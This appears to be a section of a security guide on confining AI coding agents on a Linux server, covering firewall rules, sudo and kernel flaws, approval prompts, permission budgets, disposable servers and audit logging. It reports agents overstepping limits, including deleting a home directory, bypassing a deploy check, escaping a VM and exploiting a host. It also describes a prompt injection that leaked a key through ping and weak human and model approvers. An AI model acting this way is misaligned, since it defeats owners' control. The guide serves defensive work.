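Linux records which user ID opened each network connection, so its firewall can apply rules to specific accounts. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* gives one rule that blocks a named account from the metadata address and another that blocks every account except a named one. AWS considers the second kind easier to manage safely because it keeps new software from getting access by accident.

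The agent's accounts on app1 don't need to open connections to anything, so the administrator can block all of them. These lines for nftables, a Linux firewall, do so:

```
table inet agents {
  chain output {
    type filter hook output priority filter; policy accept;
    meta skuid { "agent-read", "agent-deploy", "agent-upload" } ct state new reject
  }
}
```

The nftables wiki's *Matching packet metainformation* defines `skuid` as the user ID behind the connection. `ct state new` matches only packets that start a connection. Without that condition, the rule might lock the agent out. Red Hat's *How to block complete out going traffic using iptables* records a case in which blocking all of a user's outgoing traffic also broke that user's SSH logins. `inet` makes the table cover both IPv4 and IPv6. AWS's example rules for Linux cover only IPv4, although the metadata service can also have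 an IPv6 address.

The administrator has to save the rules in a file that the system loads at startup, or they disappear at the next reboot. AWS notes that iptables, the older firewall tool, checks only a user's primary group, so a rule for the `applog` group would not apply to `agent-read`.

A rule for a user ID covers only connections that the account's own processes open. It doesn't cover these cases:

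- If another service makes a connection for the agent, the packets carry that service's user ID. Many servers run a shared service that looks up host names, and an agent could hide small amounts of data in the names it asks for.
- Code in a release connects as `appsvc`. The `IPAddressDeny` setting in the service file has to block that.
- Packets that app1 forwards for a container have no local socket to match, as Debian's *libxt_owner.man* explains.
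- Programs on app1 can reach PostgreSQL through a Unix socket, which the firewall doesn't see. PostgreSQL has to refuse the login itself, so `agent-read` should have no database role.

The local firewall rule also can't stop the agent from sending data to the laptop, because everything the agent prints travels back over the SSH session. An agent that becomes root can delete the rule. A firewall outside app1 would still apply, but it can't distinguish between app1's accounts, so the administrator needs it to restrict the whole server and the local rule to restrict the agent.

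### Flaws in sudo and the Linux kernel

All these limits depend on software that has its own bugs. In June 2025 Todd Miller, who maintains `sudo`, disclosed two flaws in it. *CVE-2025-32463* (Todd Miller, 2025) describes the more serious one, which affected versions 1.9.14 to 1.9.17 and let a local user run commands as root even if no `sudo` rule mentioned that user. `agent-read` has no `sudo` rules, but on an affected server an agent could have become root from its diagnosis shell alone.

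Stratascale (2025), the security company that found the flaws, reports that Linux distributions received the patch on 23 June, a week before the public disclosure, which gave them time to prepare updates. On 29 September, CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the more serious flaw to its list of those that attackers were exploiting. According to SecurityWeek, federal agencies then had three weeks to deal with it. An administrator who had installed the June update would already have been safe from the flaw for three months when CISA listed it.

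*CVE-2025-32462* (Todd Miller, 2025) describes the other flaw, which made the host name in a `sudo` rule ineffective. It mainly affected organisations that share one file of rules between servers. Suppose such a file gives `agent-deploy` unrestricted `sudo` on a staging server and only the narrow rules on app1. From a shell on app1, the account could have used the staging rule to become root.

Linux distributions were less prepared for Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that dates from 2017. It let an ordinary user alter the copy of a program that Linux keeps in memory, and so become root. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) gives the early dates, and Tom's Hardware's *CISA flags actively exploited ‘Copy Fail’ Linux kernel flaw enabling root takeover* and Ubuntu's *USN-8277-1* (2026) supply the last two:

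| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Linux's security team receives a report of the flaw |
| 1 April | Developers add a fix to the main version of the kernel |
| 29 April | The flaw becomes public, and a working exploit appears within a day |
| 1 May | CISA lists the flaw as one that attackers are exploiting |
| 19 May | An Ubuntu security notice lists kernels with the fix |

When the flaw became public, the main kernel had contained the fix for four weeks, but CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2026-005* (2026) found that no distribution had shipped it. The same day, James (2026) pointed out on the oss-security mailing list that kernel series older than 6.18 had no fix. Ubuntu released a temporary update that disabled the affected part of the kernel. According to James, this workaround fails on some enterprise kernels because they have that part built in. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu,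 started its next round of kernel updates early, on 3 May, according to its *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026).

Ubuntu's automatic updates install a security fix within 24 hours, but a new kernel takes effect only after a reboot, according to *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail)* (Stanescu, 2026). A server that nobody reboots can therefore stay vulnerable for months even though the fix is installed. `uname -r` prints the running kernel's version.

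Flaws like Copy Fail are not rare. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists nine named flaws up to July 2026. All nine have public exploit code, and attackers have used two. In October, a working exploit for another root flaw became public before the kernel's developers had merged any fix. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it worked on Debian 13 and Ubuntu 26.04, among others. Most kernel flaws are far less urgent. In *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, Sultan (2026) assessed all 481 flaws published from 1 July to late July and found that, in general, none needed an emergency patch, though a few were urgent for particular systems, such as hosts that run untrusted virtual machines on certain AMD processors.

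For app1, this suggests automatic updates and a weekly reboot at a fixed time, with an extra reboot when a flaw that gives root access has a public exploit. The choice of distribution also matters. In August, four months after the disclosure of the OpenSSH flaw involving commas in certificate names, current Ubuntu releases had the fix, but Ubuntu still listed 20.04 as awaiting evaluation.

While an exploit is public and no fix exists, the developer can stop issuing diagnosis certificates. Releases can continue, because the flaws in `sudo` and Copy Fail all require an attacker to run chosen commands on the server, which `agent-deploy` can't do through the dispatcher. A malicious release could still attack the kernel as `appsvc`, so the review of signed versions matters more during that time. `NoNewPrivileges` would stop such a release from using a flaw in `sudo`, but not from attacking the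 kernel directly.

### How strong a boundary a Unix account is

All accounts on app1 share one kernel, so a single flaw like Copy Fail defeats the permissions on all of them. Some security researchers conclude that such boundaries are too weak for the newest models, which can find and exploit flaws themselves. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes a 2026 test in which a model with strong cyber abilities escaped from an ordinary virtual machine. A Unix account exposes much more of the system to attack than a virtual machine does, so it would probably contain such a model no better.

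An agent may not need an account. In October, The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reported that Anthropic had exploited a flaw in the kernel's network code to run commands as root on servers that use Multipath TCP, which can send one connection over several network paths. The flaw's severity score of 9.8 means that an attacker needs no login. Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux did not have fixes at the time.

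But much of the recorded harm involved no exploit. In December 2025, according to Docker, a developer asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository, and it ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The last argument is the user's home directory, and the developer lost all of it. If an agent ran this command as `agent-read`, the home directory would be almost empty and owned by root. The kernel would refuse to delete anything, and an agent making a careless mistake wouldn't accidentally exploit the kernel to get around that. *Sandbox Coding Agents with a Separate User Account* (joshtronic, 2026) describes moving coding agents to their own account for a similar reason, to keep them from finding privileged credentials.

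Limited accounts also make most planted instructions fail. If an attacker plants a command in a log that would print the settings file, and the agent runs it from `agent-read`, the command fails. To get the file, the attacker would have to persuade the agent to find and exploit a flaw, which takes many more steps and which a model is more likely to refuse.

Limited accounts protect least against a capable agent that is determined to finish its task. The agent that broke into Hugging Face exploited previously unknown flaws, and no attacker had told it to. The limits on app1 would still make such an agent's behaviour easier to notice. Under the old `sudo` rule, deleting the database looked like any other permitted command. From a limited account, the agent first has to write or download an exploit, and failed attempts often crash programs or the whole server.

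Someone still has to notice those signs. UCLA warns that Copy Fail alters only memory, so a later disk examination may find nothing, and an agent with root can delete app1's logs. Only records sent to another machine before the agent becomes root reliably show the attempt.

### When an agent needs its own host

The team can decide whether an agent needs a separate host by asking what the agent would gain if it became root. If the server holds only the application that the agent already releases, the agent would gain relatively little. If the server also holds other customers' data or the keys to other systems, a shell there is too great a risk, at least for a model that can find flaws on its own. An agent that does security research, or that a laboratory is testing with its safeguards off, should always have its own host. So should an agent that needs a shell on a server that the team can't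 reboot promptly.

`agent-deploy` can stay on app1, because the dispatcher runs no programs of the agent's choice. The diagnosis shell is worth moving to a small server that receives app1's logs and holds nothing else. A root-owned job on app1 can add the output of `df` to those logs every few minutes, which would have revealed the full disk in the earlier example. A few diagnoses would still need a person on app1.

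NVIDIA recommends that coding agents run as their own user where possible, and that virtualization separate their kernel from the host's. If a model can escape from a virtual machine, the separate host should be on different hardware from app1, because two virtual machines on one computer rely on the same software to isolate them. Each additional host is another system to update and reboot. Moving the agent to the new log server would not protect app1 if that server held a key for root on app1.

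## Fixed limits, temporary elevation, disposable servers and deployment without a login

Agents are useful for diagnosis because nobody has to list the steps in advance. An agent that runs `df` and finds a full disk will look for large files next, but if the disk has space, it might check the database instead. An administrator who sets permissions beforehand has to guess what the agent will need, and the permissions will be too broad for most tasks and too narrow for some.

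Christodorescu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the language model. Least privilege means giving a program the minimum it needs for its stated function, but a language model "represents all possible programs at once", so analysing the agent can't show which permissions it needs. Those can be determined only from the task, and the user who describes it may have no security training.

Suppose that N(t) is the set of permissions task t needs. An account that serves the tasks t₁ to tₙ needs at least

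F = N(t₁) ∪ N(t₂) ∪ … ∪ N(tₙ).

During a task t, everything in F that is not in N(t) is excess, and adding a task to the list can never make F smaller. A task that needs something outside F fails. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off for agents' tools, where rules loose enough for every task are too broad to block attacks and rules written for one task are too narrow for any other.

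A team can accept a fixed F, widen it temporarily, give full rights where they can do no harm, or remove the login altogether.

### A fixed account for repeated work

A fixed set of permissions suits `agent-deploy` because every release needs the same few operations. The limits also apply at night, when nobody is awake to approve requests, and a reviewer can read them all in a few minutes.

The weakness of this approach is that an agent may need to do a task nobody foresaw. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents try to find another way after a refusal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's internal incident log, in which a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check. The dispatcher on app1 has no such option, but a team that tires of its refusals may restore broader access.

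A regular review is a safer way to expand the account's permissions. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that software count how often an agent is temporarily granted each extra permission. If the agent has needed one in a large enough share of recent tasks, the software recommends making it permanent. It also recommends removing permissions the agent hasn't used. The owner decides in both cases, since frequent use doesn't prove that a permission is safe to hold all the time.

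### Temporary elevation and the person who approves it

The diagnosis certificate, which briefly gives `agent-read` a shell, is a form of temporary elevation. Temporary elevation works best for rare tasks that a person is available to approve. The extra permission must not let the agent extend its own access, which rules out root.

The main weakness is the human approval step. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this figure doesn't show whether users catch the dangerous ones. To test that, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

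Anthropic published these results while promoting an automatic replacement for the prompts. The testers were not risking their own work, which may have made them careless. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which may explain part of the decline. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% is far too low for a control that protects a server.

Independent evidence supports this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness alone doesn't seem to help. The sample was not representative, and the survey can't show what caused the difference.

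Some prompts don't give even an attentive reader enough information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

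Asking for approval less often isn't enough to solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved each action separately. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the group that used them. That group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through did so because somebody approved them.

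For app1, the developer can approve log checks in advance and review only releases and diagnosis case by case, which might mean two or three requests a week. Parkinson and colleagues recommend that the software build each request from facts it already has, such as the task and the permissions involved, rather than from the agent's explanation, which a planted instruction may have shaped. A release request should therefore show the version and the reviewed changes. Ten approvals in a row don't justify making a permission permanent, because *Let the Agent Do It?* found that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

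### A model as the approver

Fixed rules aren't subject to fatigue, but somebody has to write them in advance, which brings back the original problem. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to check each action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool output, so neither the agent nor text planted in that output can easily influence its decisions.

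Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly classified the action as dangerous but incorrectly treated something the user had said earlier as consent.

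Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands from the tester study, far more than the testers did. It is a reasonable replacement for prompts that nobody reads. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and a release on app1 is such a change.

### Paying for extra permissions from a budget

Approval systems usually judge each request separately, so an agent can collect a dangerous set of permissions one harmless request at a time. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson and colleagues propose pricing each extra permission according to those the agent already holds. The agent starts with a small baseline. Its owner sets an envelope, the most it may borrow, and the organisation sets a ceiling, a list of combinations it may never have. Extra permissions expire, and the agent pays for them by the minute from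 a budget that refills.

The cost per minute is

ρ = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₖwₖ).

Here w is the power of each borrowed permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change or send something outside. The value of s is 1.5 if a session has one of these and 3 if it has two, and the system always refuses the third. Giving a permission back doesn't reset s, because the model may still have the text it read.

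The paper works through an agent that has to fix a failing build. The agent reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then holds read and write access for six minutes at 14 units a minute, and returns both:

6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units.

If the agent had requested both for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 12 units a minute, or 240 in total, and held write access more than three times as long.

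In another example, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before the next one would exceed its budget. The ceiling blocks both attempts to publish, and the owner receives one suspicious request for 22 repositories instead of 22 separate prompts.

These numbers come from a short simulation whose parameters Parkinson and colleagues chose to make the design's behaviour visible. They state that it is not an empirical result. What they can show is a limit on borrowed power multiplied by time. If the agent starts with b units and the budget refills at r units a minute, then over m minutes this total can't exceed

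b + r × m,

plus any extra units the owner approves. With their values of 600 and 5, the limit for an hour is 900, which would cover write access to five repositories for the whole hour. This restricts how much the agent holds and for how long, not the harm it does. The paper therefore puts irreversible operations under the ceiling or requires approval for every use. The limit also fails if the agent finds a credential that the system didn't issue, such as a password in a log.

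The proposal assumes that agents will choose lower-cost permissions if they can see the costs. In a follow-up experiment on the 544 scenarios described earlier, Parkinson and colleagues added a privilege label and a cost to each tool's description. This reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels about response time had no such effect. But for four of the eight models, most of the improvement was only a delay. DeepSeek-v3.2's premature use of powerful tools fell by 12.9 percentage points, but its use of them after trying all the ordinary tools rose by 21.3 points. The experiment did not enforce a budget, so that part of the design remains untested.

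The ceiling is useful on app1 even without prices. Logs can contain both untrusted text and sensitive data, and a release changes the server. If the issuer gives each task its own identity, it can refuse an `app1-release` certificate to any task that has already received one for `app1-logs`.

### Rules for each tool call

Other systems enforce permissions between the agent and its tools. Progent checks every call to a tool, which here means a named function with defined arguments, such as `send_email(to, body)`. Its rules allow or forbid a call based on its arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows.

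A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it reads any untrusted text, and proposes changes as the work continues. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, Progent applies new rules P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that they allow nothing new. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, makes this comparison. A planted instruction may trick the model into proposing wider rules, but the change still needs approval. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions during everyday tasks, only 6% of updates did.

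Shi and colleagues report in the May 2026 version of their paper that Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The main tests used the older model GPT-4o and approved every widening of permissions automatically, so the results don't depend on careful human review. On AgentDojo, the rate was 2.5% with the initial rules alone and zero when a person reviewed the rules.

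Newer models may gain less from Progent because some of them resist attacks better. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. But resistance varies between models. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without extra safeguards.

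Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the calls a task needs, such as one hidden in an approved release.

### What a shell command hides

Rules like Progent's work well when a tool's arguments describe what will happen. For example, a rule for `release(version)` can require version 2.4.1. But many coding agents have one general tool, `bash(command)`, and a rule for it can only examine a string of text. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) similarly contrasts a shell, which permits arbitrary code, with a catalogue of specific tools, which exposes only the functions its owner has authorised. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sorts a coding agent's tools by their effect. Its labels for `read`, `write` and `edit` are precise, but its label for `bash` is just "Exec".

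Rules that allow or block commands by name leave gaps. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Claude Code, which required approval for many commands that could send data out but mistakenly exempted `ping`. The attacker planted an instruction that made the agent read a secret key and put it into the host name that `ping` would look up, which sent the key to the attacker. Users also create such gaps. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that pre-approves shell commands, and many of these rules covered an interpreter such as `python`, which can run any code.

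*Flowsh* (2026) runs each command in a sandbox and monitors which files the command reads and which servers it contacts, instead of guessing from the command's text. But for a command on app1, monitoring on the laptop would show only that `ssh` used a key and opened an encrypted connection.

The kernel on app1 checks every file that a process opens, however the agent phrased the command. But it has no record of what the developer asked for, so the two kinds of check stop different failures:

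| What the agent does | Rule on the tool call | Account on app1 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases 2.4.0 when the developer asked for 2.4.1 | Blocks it if `release` is a separate tool | Allows it if 2.4.0 is still a permitted version |
| Runs a script that opens `settings.conf` | Usually can't detect it | Denies access |
| Connects to app1 from inside a test program | Doesn't check the connection | Applies the usual limits |
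| Installs an approved version that has a bug | Allows it | Allows it |

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* for an authorization decision at every tool call, because a broad credential issued at the start doesn't show whether a later action fits the task. The MCP server suggested earlier for holding the key to app1 would allow both checks, as long as the agent has no other copy of the key.

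### Full rights on a disposable server

A team can also give the agent root on a disposable server, where root gives access to little of value. This suits open-ended work, such as trying an operating-system upgrade or finding out why a package won't install, because nobody has to predict which commands the agent will need or answer prompts. If the agent leaves the machine unable to start, as Shlegeris's agent did, the team can replace it in a few minutes.

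For the web application, the developer could use a copy of app1 with invented customer records:

1. A script outside the agent's reach creates a virtual machine from a clean image and a new key that works only there.
2. The agent logs in as root and does the work.
3. The agent submits its result as a proposed change to the application's source code or settings.
4. The script deletes the machine and the key, even if the agent reports that it needs more time.

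The disposable server has to hold nothing valuable and give no access to anything valuable elsewhere. A copy of the production database, a cloud role or a network route to app1 would each extend what the agent can reach. If the developer logs the agent in to GitHub there, the agent could delete repositories, and rebuilding the server would not restore them. Rebuilding also can't undo a leak or an attack on another computer, so the firewall should allow connections only to the outside services that the task needs.

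The agent must not be able to change the clean image either, because a hidden account or altered program there would survive every rebuild. The agent's proposed change needs the same review as any other, since it will run on a server that isn't disposable.

The main weakness of disposable servers is that production can't be one. A fault that depends on real customer records or heavy traffic may never appear on a disposable copy. Putting the real records on the copy would make the fault easier to reproduce, but the copy would then hold data worth stealing.

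### A server that fetches its own releases

The agent doesn't need to log in to release anything if app1 collects new versions itself. This is pull-based deployment. Argo CD and Flux, two programs that keep Kubernetes clusters in line with a Git repository, follow the same pattern. On a single server, a systemd service and a timer are enough:

```ini
# /etc/systemd/system/fetch-webapp.service
[Service]
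Type=oneshot
User=installer
ExecStart=/usr/local/bin/fetch-webapp

# /etc/systemd/system/fetch-webapp.timer
[Timer]
OnCalendar=*:0/5

[Install]
WantedBy=timers.target
```

Every five minutes, the timer starts a root-owned script as `installer`. The script does the following:

1. It downloads a small signed notice that contains a version, the package's checksum, a sequence number and an expiry time.
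2. It checks the signature with a public key stored on app1.
3. It stops if the sequence number is not higher than the last one it accepted.
4. It downloads the package and compares the checksum.
5. It unpacks the package, changes the `current` link and restarts the service through a narrow `sudo` rule for `installer`.

The sequence number prevents anyone from replaying an old notice. To roll back, the developer signs a new notice with a higher number that names the earlier version. The expiry time guards against an attacker who controls the download server and keeps offering the same old notice so that app1 never gets a security fix. When the newest notice expires, the script should alert the developer and leave the application running.

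With this arrangement, the agent has no release key to misuse or leak, and it can't choose when a release happens or which version app1 installs. It only proposes a code change. A person reviews the change, the build server produces the package, and the developer signs the notice.

This also moves the human decision from commands to code and plans, which people seem to examine more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. Attention doesn't explain the whole gap, since plans give people more to disagree about, but the gap fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that careful code reviewers can be careless about actions. However, Wu and colleagues also cite a study in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes relied on passing tests instead.

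As with signed packages, the protection fails if the agent can influence what gets signed. Deployment is also slower, because a new version waits up to five minutes for the timer, and systemd may start the timer up to a minute late by default. If the fetch script breaks, a person has to log in and repair it. The agent needs a way to learn whether the release worked, such as a status page that shows the running version.

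### The four approaches on app1

| Approach | How it would work on app1 | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed account | `agent-deploy` and `agent-read` use the dispatcher | Weekly releases and routine log checks | Faults that need a command nobody foresaw |
| Temporary elevation | The developer approves a short diagnosis certificate for `agent-read` | Occasional faults on the live server | Careless approval, and quick harm during the session |
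| Disposable server | The agent has root on a copy with invented records | Upgrades, experiments and faults that the copy can reproduce | No real data or traffic |
| No login | app1 fetches signed releases | Releases on many servers, or while nobody is watching | An agent that can influence what gets signed |

On a single server with a working dispatcher, fetching releases adds less protection than it would have added to the original setup. `install-webapp` already rejects unsigned packages, so the change would mainly remove a login and the agent's choice of which version to install and when. The team would then have to maintain the fetch script and a place to publish notices. The developer can reasonably keep `agent-deploy` for now and switch to fetched releases when there are several servers or when the agent starts releasing without approval.

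A disposable copy is worth setting up sooner, because the agent can use it to try commands that the dispatcher refuses. The developer then has less reason to give the accounts on app1 more permissions, and can reserve diagnosis certificates for faults that appear only on the live server.

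## Testing the limits and recording what the agent did

The limits on app1 now depend on file modes, `sudo` rules, the SSH server's settings, principals files and certificates. A mistake in any of them can give the agent more access than the administrator intended, and is easy to miss when reading configuration files. Most of these systems can show what they would permit, which the administrator can then confirm by testing.

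### Asking app1 what an account can do

`sudo -l -U agent-deploy` lists the account's `sudo` rights. On app1 it should print three rules, for the restart, the installer and the rollback. If the administrator adds a command, the exit status is 0 if the rules permit that command and 1 if they don't, according to *sudo(8)* (Todd Miller, 2025). This can catch a mistake that a reader of the list would miss. With the careless rule from earlier, `/usr/bin/systemctl * webapp.service`, the following check returns 0:

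`sudo -l -U agent-deploy /usr/bin/systemctl stop postgresql webapp.service`

Listing another user's sudo rights once required root or similarly broad permissions. Since sudo 1.9.13, an administrator can grant an account permission to list those rights and nothing else (sudo project, *The list pseudo-command*, 2023), so an automatic check doesn't have to run as root. The list doesn't cover polkit rules or group memberships, but `id agent-deploy` prints the groups.

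For SSH, this command prints the settings that apply to one account connecting from one address:

`sudo sshd -T -C user=agent-deploy,host=laptop,addr=203.0.113.7`

The output of `sshd -T`, run with a user name, should include `disableforwarding yes`, `permittty no` and `forcecommand /usr/local/bin/agent-dispatch`. If an earlier `Match` block overrides one of these, the output shows the value that takes effect. The check needs a user name because, on some versions, plain `sshd -T` stops with an error when the configuration contains a `Match User` line, as cwarfiel (2020) reported to Red Hat.

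The command reads the file on disk, but the running server rereads that file only when somebody reloads the server, according to *sshd(8)*. If somebody edits the file without reloading the server, the output shows the new settings while agents still log in under the old ones. The output also omits options in key files, principals files and certificates. For `agent-read`, it correctly prints `forcecommand none` because the forced command for log checks is in the principals file.

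When an issuer signs certificates automatically, the most useful check with `ssh-keygen -L` is to request a certificate with excessive terms, such as a 24-hour lifetime and no forced command, and print any certificate it returns. The issuer should refuse the request or return a certificate with the usual limits.

The last check lists everything that an account can write to:

```
sudo -u agent-deploy find / \( -path /proc -o -path /sys \) -prune -o \
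  ! -type l \( -writable -o -user agent-deploy \) -print 2>/dev/null
```

`sudo` runs the search with the account's normal groups, so if Docker's socket or a disk device appears in the results, the account belongs to a group that effectively gives it root access. The `-user` test adds files that the account owns but can't currently write to, since an owner can change a file's mode. For `agent-deploy`, the list should contain little except temporary directories and harmless devices such as `/dev/null`. The administrator can save the list and compare it with later results. The search misses files in directories that the account can pass through but not list.

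### Actions that must succeed and actions that must fail

These checks each test one mechanism. To test the mechanisms together, the developer can run a script that logs in as the agent would, from the permitted address, with its own key and certificates. The script has to be outside the agent's container because it can obtain certificates for all three accounts.

| Login | Action | Required result |
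|---|---|---|
| `agent-deploy` | Request `status` | Succeeds |
| `agent-upload` | Upload the signed package for the current version | Succeeds |
| `agent-deploy` | Release that version again | Succeeds |
| `agent-read`, log certificate | Request `logs 20` | Succeeds |
| `agent-read`, diagnosis certificate | Run `df` | Succeeds |
| `agent-deploy` | Request `status; id` | Dispatcher refuses |
| `agent-deploy` | Request `logs 20` | Permission denied |
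| `agent-deploy` | Release a package with an invalid signature | Installer refuses |
| `agent-deploy` | Reach PostgreSQL with `ssh -W localhost:5432` | Server refuses to forward |
| `agent-read`, log certificate | Request `release` for the current version | `sudo` refuses |
| `agent-read`, diagnosis certificate | Print `/etc/webapp/settings.conf` | Permission denied |
| `agent-read`, diagnosis certificate | Connect to another internal server | Firewall rejects |
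| `agent-deploy` | Log in with a certificate that expired ten minutes ago | Server refuses |
| `deploy` | Log in with the agent's old key | Server refuses |

The script should run after every configuration change and after updates to OpenSSH, `sudo` or the kernel. Repeating the release restarts the application, so the developer may want to run that test when traffic is low.

Testing the actions that must fail is more important, because a missing permission soon causes an error, while an excessive one can go unnoticed. Ordinary work tests the first five rows every week but may never test the other nine. The original `deploy` account, which had root and an open shell, would have passed all of the first five tests.

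A forbidden action can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's permissions. If app1 is switched off, every forbidden action fails and the nine rows look correct, so the script also needs to include actions that should succeed. It should check for the expected error message as well as the exit status, because `sudo` returns 1 both for a forbidden command and for some configuration errors. For example, if somebody moves `settings.conf` to another directory and makes it readable by everyone, the attempt to print the old path still fails, but the message changes from "Permission denied" to "No such file or directory".

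Surapani and colleagues propose a revocation test that suits the diagnosis account. A user permits an hour of work but withdraws permission after 45 minutes, and a request at minute 50 must fail. On app1, the script can open a diagnosis session, have the administrator end it, then try another command over the same connection. The test would fail if the administrator only blocked the agent at the issuer and left its sessions open.

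### From a command back to a task

When something does go wrong, the team needs to know which agent ran a command, for which task and at whose request. The SSH server supplies the first part. By default it logs each successful login, and for a certificate the line contains the key ID and serial number:

```
Accepted publickey for agent-deploy from 203.0.113.7 port 51544 ssh2:
ED25519-CERT SHA256:... ID release-1001 (serial 1001) CA ED25519 SHA256:...
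```

If 1001 is also the task's number in the team's tracker, this line connects the login to the task. An extension in the certificate could also hold the number, but extensions don't appear in this log line. The issuer must set the key ID from its own record of the task, because an agent that could choose the ID could attribute its work to somebody else's task.

The server's default log doesn't include the client's command. The dispatcher can record it with one more line, placed after the script reads the request:

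`logger -t agent-dispatch -- "session $(</proc/self/sessionid): ${request@Q}"`

`@Q` puts the request in quotation marks and encodes line breaks, so the agent can't add a line that looks like a separate log entry.

`sudo` keeps its own log, but by default only of the command it starts. If a user runs `sudo sh`, the log contains `sh` and nothing that the user does in that shell. The Linux audit system, a part of the kernel that records chosen events, fills this gap. At login, it gives the session a number and stores the account's user ID as a login ID. Every process that the session starts inherits both. When `sudo` changes the user ID to root, the login ID remains that of `agent-deploy`. These rules record every program that the two accounts start:

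```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,execveat -F auid=agent-deploy -k agents
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,execveat -F auid=agent-read -k agents
```

`auid` is the login ID, and `execve` and `execveat` are the kernel functions that start a program. Two similar rules with `arch=b32` cover 32-bit programs. The administrator should also set `--loginuid-immutable`, because a root process can otherwise change its own login ID.

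An investigator who wants to know who restarted the application can now work back through three records:

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Audit record of the command | Session 57, login ID `agent-deploy`, user ID root, `systemctl restart webapp.service` |
| Audit record of the login | Process 4242 opened session 57 |
| SSH server's log | Process 4242 accepted certificate `release-1001`, serial 1001 |

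Linux reuses process numbers, so the times have to match as well.

The audit trail back to the agent ends at a release, because `systemctl` only asks systemd to restart the application, and systemd starts the new process without a login ID. If the new version deletes customer records, the audit records won't link the deletion to the agent, and the investigator has to find out which release installed that version. An intruder who exploits the application is equally hard to identify. Elastic, which sells security monitoring, points out that such an intruder's commands can look like a legitimate service account's normal activity.

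A certificate also can't show why the agent ran a command. If a planted instruction diverts the agent during task 1001, the logs still list the resulting commands under task 1001. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that somebody used a key from proof that a person intended the effect, and consider the second an open problem. They recommend keeping the original request, the permissions in force, each command's input and output, and every decision to allow or refuse a command. A reviewer who has the original request can at least see that nobody asked for the command.

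According to *sshd_config(5)*, the server can also pass the key ID to a program named in `AuthorizedPrincipalsCommand`, which determines at each login which principals to accept. If that program checked whether the task was still open, app1 could refuse a valid certificate as soon as somebody closed the task.

### Shared accounts

None of this works if the developer and the agent both log in as `deploy` with the same key, because every login record and later audit record will contain the same account and key. Separate certificates would distinguish the logins, but the developer and agent would still own the same files and could alter each other's scripts. If the agent shares the developer's open connection, as MIT CSAIL's guide suggests, there is only one login record for both.

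Investigators then have to guess from behaviour, as Clark did in Sysdig's case. Elastic lists some signs of an agent, such as repeating a command seconds after it has succeeded, or following a sophisticated exploit with a malformed command. It recommends using these only as supporting evidence.

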